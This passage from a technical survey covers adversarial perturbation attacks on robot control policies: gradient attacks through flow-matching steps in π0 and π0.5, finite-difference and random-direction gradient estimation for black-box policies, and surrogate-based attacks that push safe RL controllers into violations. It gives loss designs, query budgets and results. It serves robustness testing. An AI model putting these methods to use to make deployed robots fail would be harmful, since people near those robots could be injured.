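dxₖ₊₁/dδ = (I + Jₖ/K) dxₖ/dδ + (1/K) ∂vₖ/∂δ.

Jₖ is the derivative of the velocity with respect to xₖ, I is the identity matrix, and ∂vₖ/∂δ is the direct effect of the image perturbation on the velocity. Applying this rule K times gives the gradient of the finished action, which is a sum of K direct effects, each altered by the steps that follow it.

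A flow-matching policy outputs continuous actions, so a squared or unsquared distance between actions already accounts for the size of an error, without computing an expected action. A full gradient is harder to use because it passes through all K steps. It takes about K times as much computation as a gradient through one step, and its terms may point in different directions. The attacker also has to start the clean and attacked runs from the same noise, or part of the difference between their actions will come from the noise rather than the image.

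### The Tau-Path Coupled Attack on π0.5

Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, asked whether an attack works better when its loss also covers the steps between noise and action. They attacked π0.5, the successor to π0, running with five flow steps. The robot executes five actions from each chunk and then takes new images, and the attack computes a new perturbation for each new set of images.

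The Tau-Path Coupled Attack (TPCA) raises a loss with two main terms:

- The endpoint term is the average distance between the attacked and clean actions, over the five actions that the robot will execute.
- The path term is the average distance between the attacked and clean velocities, over the five flow steps.

The weight of the path term rises from 0.24 to 0.6 as the endpoint term grows. This keeps the attack from using its perturbation budget on the velocities before the action has begun to change.

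The comparison attack is PGD with the path term's weight set to zero. Everything else is identical, including the smaller terms in the loss and the 40 gradient steps per observation without restarts. Both attacks have to run the whole chain, so the path term adds little computation. The table shows results on one LIBERO-Spatial task, averaged over eight or nine random seeds.

| Budget | Fall in success, PGD | Fall in success, TPCA | Action shift, PGD | Action shift, TPCA |
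|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.41 | 1.91 |
| 2/255 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.43 |
| 1/255 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.48 |

TPCA moved the action further at every budget, and in 25 of the 26 paired seeds. The evidence on task failure is weaker. At 3/255 both attacks make the robot fail almost every time. The gap is 0.04 at 2/255, which is smaller than its standard error, and 0.21 at 1/255, which is a little over twice its standard error. The paper's significance tests cover only the action shift.

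The step size may also have limited both attacks at the smallest budget. Pan and colleagues kept it at 0.007 for every budget, but at a budget of 1/255 the allowed range is 0.0078 wide. A typical step therefore moves a pixel almost the full width of the range, which makes a fine search difficult. The comparison is fair in computation, but PGD with smaller steps might have narrowed the gap.

The drop in success depended more on the task than on the loss used in the attack. At a perturbation bound of 2/255, TPCA lowered success by 0.91 on the main task but by only 0.35 and 0.47 on two others from the same suite. PGD lowered it by 0.87, 0.22 and 0.43 on the same three tasks. At 1/255, neither attack caused more than a few failures on the other two tasks, though TPCA still shifted the actions further than PGD did.

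Pan and colleagues limit their conclusion to the π0.5 model and the three simulated tasks they tested. They do not claim that other flow-matching policies or real robots would respond the same way. They also warn that a larger action shift is not a measure of physical harm, since they did not record collisions or contact forces.

### When flow steps pull in different directions

An earlier benchmark found π0 much more resistant to simple perturbations than token models such as OpenVLA. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, argue that this robustness was largely illusory because the attacks did not account for the flow steps. They used a small patch, computed once and applied to every image, so their numbers are not comparable with those for bounded whole-image perturbations. Their analysis of the gradient still applies to bounded perturbations.

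The attack maximised the change in velocity at some of π0's usual ten flow steps. The table shows the share of normally successful rollouts that each version of the attack caused to fail, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Flow steps in the loss | Success broken |
|---|---|
| First only | 99.8% |
| First three | 77.5% |
| First five | 79.7% |

Including more flow-matching steps in the attack weakened it, because a change to the image that raises the velocity error at one step can lower it at another. Tae and Lee found that the gradients for neighbouring steps mostly pointed in similar directions, but those for the first and last steps partly opposed each other, with a cosine similarity of about −0.35. The sum of the gradients for all ten steps was only 45 percent as long as it would have been if they had all pointed in the same direction.

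When gradients from different steps have opposite signs at a pixel, the larger ones determine which way PGD moves it, and that undoes progress on the other steps. The same happens across the images used to compute a universal perturbation. The shorter total gradient is not a problem in itself, since PGD uses only the signs.

To test this explanation, Tae and Lee used PCGrad, a method from multi-task training that removes from each gradient the part that directly opposes another. The attack on the first five steps then turned 100 percent of successes into failures, up from 77 percent. With all ten steps in the loss, the figure rose only from 14.9 to 30.9 percent, so gradient conflict explains part of the attack's weakness but perhaps not all of it.

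Attacks on any one of the first six steps worked almost every time, while those on the last four hardly worked at all. Tae and Lee's explanation is that an early error has more steps in which to grow, but more steps do not necessarily make an error grow. If only one action a fits the image, the ideal velocity is (a − x)/(1 − τ), which always points from the current position x to a, so the last step lands on a regardless of earlier errors. An early error can survive if it carries the sample towards a different plausible action. In one test, Tae and Lee showed the model the patch at a single early step and clean images afterwards. The deviation first shrank, as the formula predicts, and then grew about threefold. In an actual attack the patch is present at every step, so there are no clean steps to correct the error.

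The comparison attack maximised the change in the finished action, backpropagating through all ten steps, and used the same 500 PGD steps as DRIFT. It turned only 13.2 percent of π0's successes into failures, compared with 3.7 percent for a random patch. A tester who relied on this weak loss alone would have wrongly called the model robust. Athalye and colleagues had listed long chains of computation as a cause of gradient masking in classifiers, and this looks like a milder case, in which the gradient exists but leads to a poor solution.

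Restarts might have revealed the problem. Against π0.5 on LIBERO-Spatial, the same comparison attack broke an average of 34.7 percent of successes over three runs, with a standard deviation of 46.2 percentage points, so one run must have broken most of the successes and the other two very few. Keeping the best run, as PGD with restarts does, would have made the model look much more vulnerable.

Full-chain gradients are not always weak. Pan and colleagues' PGD attack also backpropagated from the finished action through the whole chain, and it made π0.5 fail almost every time at 3/255. Their perturbation covered the whole image, they recomputed it for each observation, and their chain had five steps instead of ten. Any of these differences could explain the stronger result.

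Findings also differ on which steps to include. Pan and colleagues strengthened their attack by adding all five steps to the endpoint loss, but did not try the first alone. Ye and colleagues compared flow times in their targeted whole-image attack, which pulls the velocity towards the one needed for a different task. A loss at τ = 0.75 alone redirected the robot in 91.6 percent of rollouts, although DRIFT failed at such late steps. Adding τ = 0.5 raised the rate to 95.2 percent, but also adding τ = 0.25 lowered it to 89.2 percent. A tester therefore has to try several choices of steps and report the strongest result.

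### Token and flow models under the same budget

Ye and colleagues attacked several designs on the same tasks with the same budget of 8/255, so their results can be compared more directly. The table gives the share of rollouts in which the robot completed the attacker's task on layouts used to build the attack.

| Model | How it outputs actions | Attack on recorded images | Attack updated from rollouts |
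|---|---|---|---|
| FAST | Tokens | 11.6% | 56.8% |
| OFT | Direct regression | 28.4% | 94.0% |
| PI | Flow matching | 54.8% | 89.2% |
| GR00T | Flow matching | 63.2% | 96.4% |
| LangForce | Flow matching | 76.4% | 89.6% |

Neither action tokens nor flow matching protects a model in general. With whole-image perturbations, the token model was the hardest to redirect, the reverse of what the earlier benchmark of simple perturbations suggested. The way it outputs actions may not be the reason, because its language model is also older and smaller than those of the other four. With patches, the regression model was the hardest to redirect, at 19.2 percent, compared with 58.8 percent for the token model.

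The number of flow steps can also change the model's clean performance. *ProbeFlow* (2026) reports success rates on LIBERO of 92.5 percent with 50 steps, 89.0 percent with ten and 86.9 percent with five. The results of an attack on π0.5 with five steps and one on π0 with ten may therefore differ because of the step count as well as the model.

### Action chunks and cameras

OpenVLA takes a new image before every action, while Pan and colleagues' π0.5 executes five actions per image. In a rollout of 200 actions, an attacker who recomputes the perturbation for every image must do so 200 times for OpenVLA and 40 times for π0.5, but each perturbation of π0.5 affects five actions. The loss should cover only the actions that the robot will execute, because an error in the sixth action of a chunk has no effect if the robot discards that action and takes a new image.

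Chunk length also affects how well a policy works without an attack. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) reports that the success of flow-matching models first rises and then falls as they execute more of each chunk. *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that longer chunks lowered success on LIBERO-Spatial from 98.6 to 64.4 percent. *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff of SmolVLA* (2026) reports that SmolVLA, a small flow-matching model, succeeds 75.9 percent of the time when the robot executes one action per chunk and 53.9 percent when it executes all 50. If an attack reduced both versions to 40 percent, the first would lose 36 points and the second 14, even though they would be equally reliable under attack.

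The damage from an attack can outlast the perturbation, so attacking a tenth of the images can affect far more than a tenth of the actions. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) removed an adversarial patch partway through a rollout and found that, five chunks later, OpenVLA still did worse than it did after a random patch. On LIBERO-Long, the robot spent an average of 8.9 steps in contact with the scene in attacked rollouts, 3.9 with a random patch and 0.5 with no patch. The attack also pushed the arm in a consistent direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.81 between successive deviations, compared with 0.37 for the random patch. Consistency alone did not explain the damage, because the robot recovered more often when the experimenters fixed the deviations in one direction.

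The models also use different numbers of cameras, which makes them harder to compare. OpenVLA uses one, while π0 and π0.5 also use a wrist camera. An L-infinity budget limits the change to each value but not the number of images. Two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels have 301,056 values, twice as many as one. If both images matter equally, the linear argument from the classifier section suggests that perturbing both has about √2 times the effect of perturbing a one-camera model's image, at the same ε and for outputs of the same size.

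A camera that the attacker leaves alone can hide a weakness in how the model uses the other camera. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) cites tests of OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, in which the main camera was moved to new positions. The model succeeded in 56.4 percent of rollouts with its wrist camera and in 10.4 percent without it. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) suggests that extra views may also help against patches, but acknowledges that the models it compared differ in other ways.

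*RefCloth* (2026) tested π0.5's main and wrist camera views separately using a printed tablecloth pattern, an unbounded change to the scene. Applying the pattern only to the main view lowered success by 10 points, and applying it only to the wrist view lowered success by 23. The pattern covered about 35 percent of the wrist image but only 12 percent of the main one, so the larger drop does not necessarily mean that the model is more sensitive to changes in the wrist view. Of the 98 rollouts that succeeded without the pattern, 38 failed only when it appeared in both views, so a test that perturbed one camera at a time would have counted them as robust.

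## Estimating gradients one input at a time: Xiao et al.

Most of the attacks in the previous section need the model's weights. An attacker who can only query the policy has to use zeroth-order estimation. The most direct form is to change one input value slightly, see how much the loss changes, and repeat for every other value. Xiao and colleagues used this method against policies for a driving simulator, Atari games and simulated walking robots. They described it in 2019 and published a revised version in 2022.

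### The central difference

To estimate the slope of the loss L for input i, the attacker queries the policy twice, once with that value raised by a small amount h and once with it lowered by h:

slopeᵢ ≈ [ L(s + h·eᵢ) − L(s − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h.

Here s is the observation, and eᵢ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i. Suppose the loss is x³ and x is 1, where the true slope is 3. With h = 0.1, the losses at 1.1 and 0.9 are 1.331 and 0.729, so the estimate is 0.602 / 0.2 = 3.01. With h = 0.05, the estimate is 3.0025, so halving h cuts the error to a quarter.

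The error shrinks with the square of h because curvature affects both queries equally. For a smooth loss,

L(x ± h) = L(x) ± hL′(x) + (h²/2)L″(x) ± (h³/6)L‴(x) + …

Subtracting the expansion of L(x − h) from that of L(x + h) removes the L″ term, and dividing by 2h leaves L′(x) + (h²/6)L‴(x) + …. A one-sided difference, which compares L(x + h) with L(x), keeps the L″ term and gives 3.31 in the example with h = 0.1. However, it needs only d + 1 queries for d inputs instead of 2d, because every comparison uses the same L(x).

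A smaller h stops helping when the loss values are rounded. Suppose the true slope is 0.2 and the attacker sees the loss to three decimal places. With h = 0.001, the two losses differ by only 0.0004. They usually round to the same value, which gives an estimated slope of 0. Otherwise, the estimate is 0.5.

Random outputs cause a similar problem. If identical queries give losses that vary with a standard deviation of 0.001, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.07 at h = 0.01 but 0.7 at h = 0.001. At the smaller step, the estimate of a slope of 0.2 has the right sign only about 61 percent of the time. *You Only Query Once* (2021) describes the same trade-off, in which a large step biases the estimate and a small one makes it unstable. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) proposes making a classifier's outputs random as a defence.

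Diffusion and flow-matching policies have random outputs, so an attacker has to start both queries from the same noise or average over many repeats. An interface that accepts only 8-bit images also rounds away any step h below about 0.002.

### From an estimate to an attack

The estimated slopes replace the gradient in FGSM or PGD. Both methods use only the signs of the slopes, so estimation errors matter only if they change a sign. If the signs are right for inputs that account for 90 percent of the sum of the absolute slopes and wrong for the rest, a linear loss still changes by 80 percent of the maximum.

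*ZOO* (2017) had already attacked image classifiers with central differences. It came close to the leading white-box attack of the time, though with more iterations, and did much better than attacks computed on a substitute model. *Prior Convictions* (2018) credits it as the first PGD-based attack to use finite differences, but calls the number of queries prohibitive. *AutoZOOM* (2018) gives the size of an ImageNet input as 299 × 299 × 3, or about 270,000 values. At two queries per value, one full estimate would take more than half a million queries. *AutoZOOM* instead changes all the values at once in random directions, a method the next section covers.

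Xiao and colleagues took the method from a 2017 attack on classifiers by Bhagoji and colleagues and gave it a loss suited to policies. They pick the action with the lowest Q-value as a target. For a policy with a few actions, the loss is the cross-entropy towards that action, and for continuous commands it is the squared distance from it. The attacker wants this loss to fall, so the FGSM step is

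δ = −ε · sign(estimated gradient).

To compute this loss, the attacker needs more than the robot's observed behavior. Choosing the target requires Q-values, which for the walking robots come from the critic. The policy uses the critic in training but not when it acts, so a deployed robot might not contain one. For a policy that chooses among a few actions, the attacker also needs the probabilities or Q-values behind each choice. If the attacker sees only the chosen action, both queries almost always return the same output, and the estimated slope is zero.

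### What the queries cost

A central-difference estimate takes two queries per input value. The table assumes 100 queries a second.

| Input | Values | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper's readings | 11 | 22 | 0.22 s |
| 84 by 84 image, one value per pixel | 7,056 | 14,112 | 141 s |
| Four such images, as in Atari | 28,224 | 56,448 | 564 s |
| Twelve channels, as in driving | 84,672 | 169,344 | 1,693 s |

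A robot that makes ten decisions a second leaves the attacker 0.1 seconds for each. At this query rate, estimating the gradient takes about 0.2 seconds for Hopper's 11 readings and about 140 seconds for the single-channel image. PGD needs a new estimate at every step, so 40 steps on that image would take over an hour and a half.

The queries for one estimate don't depend on each other, so an attacker with enough copies of the policy can run them in parallel. Xiao and colleagues consider a company that either ships customers an executable copy of the policy or offers it as an online service. A customer with a copy can query it as fast as the hardware allows, but may also be able to extract the weights, which would make estimation unnecessary. An online service would receive thousands of nearly identical images for every frame, which its operator could easily notice.

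For images, finite differences are much slower than FGSM, although the 2019 version suggests they can be faster because they avoid backpropagation. FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass, while the image estimates that Xiao and colleagues report all need more than 1,200 forward passes.

Xiao and colleagues calculate that a full gradient estimate for the driving policy takes 14,112 queries (84 × 84 × 2). But the policy's first layer takes 12 channels, probably four frames with three colours each, so estimating every value separately would take 169,344 queries. The lower figure is correct if the attacker raises or lowers all 12 values at a pixel position together, or perturbs only one channel.

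Sharing a change across channels saves queries but weakens the attack. Suppose the slopes of the loss for red, green and blue at one pixel are 3, −2 and −2. An attacker who changes each colour separately by ε can raise the loss by 7ε. The effect of a shared change depends on the sum of the slopes, −1, so lowering all three colours by ε raises the loss by ε. If the 12 slopes at each pixel had random, independent signs, sharing would keep about 1/√12, or 29 percent, of the effect. The driving attack nearly matched white-box FGSM, so if the channels did share one change, the policy was fragile enough for the weaker perturbation to suffice.

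### Searching near large slopes

Xiao and colleagues reduced the number of queries by estimating only some of the slopes. In the gradient for a photograph, they found that large slopes cluster in certain regions. Their adaptive sampling method works as follows:

1. Choose k pixels at random and estimate their slopes with central differences.
2. Keep the pixels whose slopes are at least θ in size.
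3. Estimate the slopes of those pixels' neighbours, skipping any already done.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for n iterations.

Any slope that the method never estimates stays at zero, so FGSM leaves that pixel alone.

The method beats random sampling if a neighbour of a pixel with a large slope is more likely than an average pixel to have a large slope too. Suppose 10 percent of all pixels have large slopes, but 60 percent of such pixels' neighbours do. Then six in ten of the later estimates find a large slope, compared with one in ten for random sampling. Xiao and colleagues proved a version of this condition. They also bounded the total error of the estimate, adding up the absolute errors of all the slopes:

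error ≤ S·C·h² + (d − S)·θ,

where S is the number of slopes of size θ or more, and C depends on how sharply the loss curves. The first part is the central-difference error on the slopes the method estimates, and the second allows an error of up to θ for each slope it skips. The bound assumes that the method finds every large slope. A cluster that contains none of the initial random pixels can escape the search, so the guarantee may not hold in practice.

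*DeepSearch* (2019), an attack on classifiers, uses the similarity of neighbouring pixels in another way. It divides the image into square blocks and moves all the pixels in a block together. An 84 by 84 image has 441 blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, so central differences would take 882 queries. The drawback, as with sharing across channels, is that opposite slopes within a block cancel.

### Results on the driving policy

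TORCS is a car-racing simulator. The policy chooses among nine combinations of steering and acceleration. Without an attack, it earned a reward of 571.4 in the first 500 frames. The transfer attack in the table uses another policy that the attacker trained in the same simulator.

| Attack | Queries per frame | Reward, ε = 0.05 | Reward, ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box FGSM | – | 5.8 | 5.9 |
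| Transfer | 0 | 45.2 | 18.6 |
| Full central differences | 14,112 | 11.9 | 14.9 |
| Adaptive, 10 iterations | about 1,230 | 220.6 | 22.3 |
| Adaptive, 20 iterations | about 2,040 | 89.8 | 23.6 |
| Adaptive, 40 iterations | about 3,530 | 43.2 | 18.9 |

The full estimate did nearly as much damage as the exact gradient, and at the smaller budget it left the car with much less reward than the transfer attack did. Adaptive sampling with 40 iterations used a quarter as many queries as the full estimate, but it only matched the transfer attack, which used a substitute policy and no queries.

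The budgets are large, at about 13 and 26 intensity levels of an 8-bit image. At ε = 0.10, every attack removed at least 95 percent of the reward, so that column is little help in judging which is best. At the smaller budget, the number of iterations mattered a lot. With 100 iterations, which Xiao and colleagues used in a later test, the search needed 5,926 queries per frame, or 42 percent of the full number. At 100 queries a second, one frame would still take 59 seconds.

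### One estimate for all later frames

Neighbouring video frames are similar, so Xiao and colleagues computed one perturbation from the first few frames and added it to every later one. This is a universal perturbation, like those Kalra and colleagues used on robot arms, but computed from estimated gradients. The table gives the driving reward over 500 frames at ε = 0.05.

| Source of the perturbation | First 10 frames | First 60 frames |
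|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 581.7 | 604.2 |
| White-box gradients, all frames | 8.6 | 22.6 |
| Central differences, all frames | 9.4 | 27.4 |
| Central differences, a fifth of frames, highest Q-variance | 400.8 | 30.3 |
| Central differences, a fifth of frames, lowest Q-variance | 571.6 | 302.5 |

Random noise did not lower the reward, so the damage comes from the direction of the perturbation. The noise was smaller on average than the attack's full-sized steps, but that can't explain such a large difference in reward. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) argues that studies of attacks on policies should always have used random noise as their baseline.

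Computing a perturbation from all of the first ten frames takes 141,120 queries, or about 24 minutes at 100 queries a second, although the ten frames go by in one second. Xiao and colleagues classify the reuse attack as real-time, which is true only once the perturbation is ready. An attacker could compute it from an earlier recording and then add it to each frame without further queries. The car earned more reward when the attack used 60 frames instead of ten, probably partly because it drove undisturbed for longer at the start.

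The last two rows of the table concern which frames to use. The Q-variance of a frame measures how much the Q-values of the available actions differ, and is high when the choice of action matters. Of the first 60 frames, the 12 with the highest Q-variance gave a far stronger perturbation than the 12 with the lowest. When Xiao and colleagues combined this selection with adaptive sampling, the reward was 334.4 with 40 iterations and 28.7 with 100. The 100-iteration version took about 71,000 queries.

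Xiao and colleagues also offer a proof that attacking high-variance frames lowers the total reward more, but the proof supports the experiment only weakly. It assumes that a wider spread of Q-values always leads to a bigger loss when the attack changes the action. It also covers only attacks on a single frame, while the experiment used the selected frames to build a pattern for hundreds of others.

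They then used the same combination to make a printed patch for a Vector, a small toy robot that drives around an enclosure. Directly in front of the robot, the patch produced the attacker's chosen action from 50 percent of viewing angles, compared with 55 percent for a white-box patch. With 50 angles, chance could easily explain the difference.

### Atari games and walking robots

The other tests used smaller budgets. The reuse column refers to the combined method, with 100 iterations and the selected fifth of the first 60 frames.

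| Task and ε | No attack | White-box | Transfer | Central differences | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 0.005 | 6 | −14 | −14 | −13 | −9 |
| Enduro, 0.005 | 43 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 27 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.005 | 8,257 | 3,448 | 2,150 | 6,174 | 8,264 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.01 | 8,257 | 980 | 1,022 | 1,274 | 1,498 |
| Hopper, 0.005 | 3,061 | 1,703 | 1,737 | 1,731 | 1,844 |
| Hopper, 0.01 | 3,061 | 1,687 | 1,694 | 1,711 | 1,719 |

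In the two Atari games, query-based attacks were barely more effective than transfer attacks. On HalfCheetah at the smaller budget, the transfer attack was stronger than the white-box one. Athalye and colleagues list such a result as a warning sign that a gradient attack isn't working properly.

The central-difference result on HalfCheetah is also odd. HalfCheetah has only 17 readings, so 34 queries should reproduce the gradient almost exactly, yet the reward was 6,174, compared with 3,448 under white-box FGSM. Estimation error can't plausibly explain that gap. The two attacks may have used different losses, or the reward may vary a lot between rollouts.

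Xiao and colleagues label all these rewards as totals for the first 500 frames. But for the two walking robots, the figures without an attack equal their rewards for full rollouts of 1,000 steps. If the attacked figures covered only 500 frames, Hopper would have done no worse under attack than usual. HalfCheetah earned 8,264 under the reuse attack, about its full-rollout reward, so the label is probably wrong and the other figures cover full rollouts too.

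### Surrogates trained by imitation

The 2019 version also tested querying the target only before the attack starts. The attacker sends the target a set of observations, records the Q-values it returns, and trains a surrogate policy to reproduce them. Because the attacker knows the surrogate's weights, they can run FGSM on it for each new frame without querying the target again.

The training loss is the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, with the target's Q-values divided by a temperature τ before the softmax. A low temperature makes small preferences easier to copy. If two actions have Q-values of 10.0 and 9.9, their probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48 at τ = 1 but 0.73 and 0.27 at τ = 0.1.

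On the driving policy, imitation surrogates produced stronger attacks than policies the attacker had trained independently, whether or not the surrogate had the target's architecture. A surrogate trained from scratch learns the same task, but an imitation surrogate also learns the target's particular behavior. Imitation can also require relatively few queries, because the 14,112 queries needed for one full central-difference estimate would provide Q-values for 14,112 training frames.

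### Attacking safe controllers from recordings

An attacker may be able to build a surrogate without any queries. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked controllers trained to earn reward while avoiding safety violations, such as speeding or leaving a corridor. Their attacker has 20 recorded rollouts of safe behaviour and access to a simulator of the same task, and uses them to train three models:

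- a surrogate policy, which practises the task in the simulator
- a dynamics model f, which predicts the next observation from the current one and an action
- a score c, which is low for observations from the safe recordings and high for those the surrogate reaches

The attack then looks for the perturbation that maximises

c( f(o, π̂(o + δ)) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where π̂ is the surrogate. The dynamics model receives the true observation o, because the perturbation changes what the policy sees and not where the robot is. The search takes 25 PGD steps of 0.05ε. All the gradients come from the attacker's own models.

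The table gives the average number of steps with a violation, out of at most 300, on four simulated tasks with ε = 0.10. The last column uses the same kind of score but takes gradients through the real controller. The surrogate figures come from 50 rollouts and the others from 20.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Surrogate | Controller's own gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.7 | 39.1 | 96.8 | 100.7 |
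| CarRun | 0.1 | 34.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| DroneCircle | 0.0 | 11.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 |
| DroneRun | 0.0 | 128.8 | 65.6 | 267.1 |

On CarCircle, attacks using the surrogate's gradients did almost as much damage as attacks using the controller's own. On DroneRun, the surrogate's gradients did only half as much damage as random noise, while the controller's did twice as much as noise. An attacker with query access could estimate the controller's gradients with central differences, so the gap between the last two columns is roughly the extra damage that queries would allow.

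Fan and colleagues tested 15 combinations of task and budget, with a driving simulator among the tasks. The surrogate attack beat random noise in 12 of them. In seven it also beat two attacks that used the controller's critics, so a better objective can make up for less access to the controller.

An attack can make a robot much less safe while barely lowering its reward. In the driving simulator, the attack raised the average number of speeding steps from 0.01 to 11.93, while the reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. Counting total violations can also understate an attack's strength if the attack ends the rollout early. On DroneCircle, violations per step kept rising with the budget, but crashes cut the rollouts short and lowered the total.

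The recordings need not come from the controller under attack. Across 11 pairings of independently trained controllers, attacks based on one controller's recordings were about as strong against the other as attacks based on the target's own recordings. However, the attack beat random noise in only 19 of 33 cases with the target's own recordings, compared with 25 of 33 with the other controller's. On CarRun, training the score on the targets' own recordings had failed, and training it on another controller's recordings fixed the problem.

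The team also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. The perturbation changed the 130 numbers that an encoder produces from the camera image and speed sensors, so the attacker needed access to the robot's software. At ε = 0.1, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, compared with none of 5 under random noise and none of 20 without an attack. When the attack used the controller's own gradients, the robot left the track in all 5 runs. Central differences on 130 numbers would take 260 queries per decision.

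Fan and colleagues tried two kinds of defence. Controllers trained with a smoothness penalty like the one Zhang and colleagues used on walking robots had fewer violations on every task. The best one cut the CarCircle figure from 96.8 to 0.8, though the figure was still 7.5 when the attack used the controller's own gradients. On DroneRun, controllers trained this way earned a reward of 553 without an attack, instead of 1,137. Adversarial training gave inconsistent protection, and on DroneRun the attack caused more violations than it did without that training. Adding noise or random behaviour to the recordings was also unreliable, and in some tests it made the attack several times stronger.

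### When queries beat a surrogate

Central differences work best when the policy has few inputs and returns precise outputs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems*, attacked a policy that decides when a delivery vehicle's engine should recharge its battery. Its input has seven values, so each gradient estimate takes 14 queries. With h = 0.0001, perturbations based on the estimated gradient did almost exactly as much damage as those based on the true one. Perturbations computed on a separately trained policy did less damage, and those computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm did even less.

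Querying the target policy is also more useful when perturbations transfer poorly, as they did between two training runs of Kalra and colleagues' diffusion policy on Lift. Central differences could in principle find the weakness that the transferred perturbation missed, but each gradient estimate would take 84,672 queries for two 84 by 84 colour images, and the policy's random outputs would add noise.

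A surrogate works better when the input is large, the robot moves quickly or the target reveals only its actions. But it needs something to learn from, usually the target's outputs, recordings or a simulator of the task. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2020) considered attackers who cannot use the target's environment and can only eavesdrop on its actions and rewards. These attackers trained surrogates on related tasks, and their perturbations still caused severe damage.

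Some query attacks don't use gradients. *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses a genetic algorithm to choose a few pixels and new values for them. The algorithm repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates so far, and each query shows whether another action has become more probable than the original one. In the Atari game Breakout, changing a single pixel per frame lowered the score significantly. Such an attack limits how many pixels change rather than how much each one changes, so it suits a different threat model from the L-infinity budget.

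Testers who have the weights can still use central differences to look for gradient masking. If a policy rounds its inputs, backpropagation gives slopes of zero, but two queries on either side of a rounding step give different losses. Checking a few hundred randomly chosen inputs this way takes under a thousand queries, and a clear mismatch with the backpropagated gradient means a good score under FGSM or PGD can't be trusted.

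## Estimating gradients in random directions: Yang et al.

Central differences need two queries for every input value, or 42,336 to estimate one gradient for an 84 by 84 colour image. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which James Spall published in 1992, changes every value at once and needs only two queries, but its estimate is very noisy. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, used SPSA to design the surface of an object that makes VLAs fail. Their estimator can also be used in L-infinity attacks, but their success rates do not apply to those attacks because they did not limit each pixel to a small change.

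### Two queries for all the slopes

The attacker draws a random list of signs Δ, with +1 or −1 for each input, and queries the policy at x + cΔ and x − cΔ, where c is a small step. The estimated slope for input i is

ĝᵢ = [ L(x + cΔ) − L(x − cΔ) ] / (2cΔᵢ).

Suppose a linear loss has two inputs with slopes 3 and −2. If both signs in Δ are positive, the slope along Δ is 3 − 2 = 1, and the estimate is (1, 1). If the signs are + and −, the slope is 3 + 2 = 5, and the estimate is (5, −5). Reversing both signs in either case gives the same estimate. The two estimates are equally likely, and although each is wrong, their average is (3, −2), the true gradient.

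With more inputs, the estimate is, to first order,

ĝᵢ = gᵢ + Σ gⱼΔⱼΔᵢ, summed over all j other than i.

The first term is the slope the attacker wants, and the sum is error from all the other inputs. Each product ΔⱼΔᵢ is +1 as often as −1, so this error averages to zero. Curvature cancels between the two queries, as it does in a central difference, leaving only a small bias proportional to c².

### What one pair of queries is worth

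The interference grows with the number of inputs. If all d slopes have the same size g, the interference in each estimated slope has a standard deviation of g√(d − 1). This equals the size of the slope for two inputs and is about 145 times that size for an image with 21,168 inputs.

A sign step based on one pair moves the whole image by ε along Δ or by ε along −Δ, whichever gave the higher loss. The attacker has learned only which of two opposite random patterns is worse. On average, the step raises a linear loss by

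ε · g · √(2d/π),

which is about 116εg for 21,168 inputs. FGSM with the true gradient raises it by 21,168εg. One pair therefore achieves √(2/(πd)), or about 0.55 percent, of what FGSM achieves. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the size many VLAs use, the share is 0.21 percent.

Equal slopes are the worst case for this ratio. If only 1 percent of the inputs affect the loss and their slopes are equal, one pair gives a ratio of 5.5 percent.

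Averaging over q pairs of queries, each with new random signs, divides the noise by √q. The table compares this with using the same number of queries to take central differences for q randomly chosen inputs, leaving the other inputs unchanged. It shows the expected share of FGSM's gain that each method achieves for a linear loss with 21,168 slopes of equal magnitude.

| Pairs | Queries | Random signs, averaged | Central differences |
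|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.55% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 200 | 5.5% | 0.47% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 17% | 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 51% | 47% |
| 21,168 | 42,336 | 68% | 100% |

With 100 pairs, random directions gain almost 12 times as much as central differences. The advantage shrinks with more pairs, and beyond about 11,000 pairs, central differences are better because each one measures its slope without interference.

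The attacker can take a small PGD step after every pair instead of averaging over many pairs first. The random parts of successive steps partly cancel, while the parts along the true gradient add up.

### Smoothing the loss

Natural evolution strategies (NES) use directions u drawn from a bell curve instead of random signs. With n pairs and a search radius σ, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/2nσ) Σₖ [ L(x + σuₖ) − L(x − σuₖ) ] uₖ.

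This is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a smoothed loss, the average of L over random points around x. With thousands of inputs, the estimate is practically as noisy as one made with random signs.

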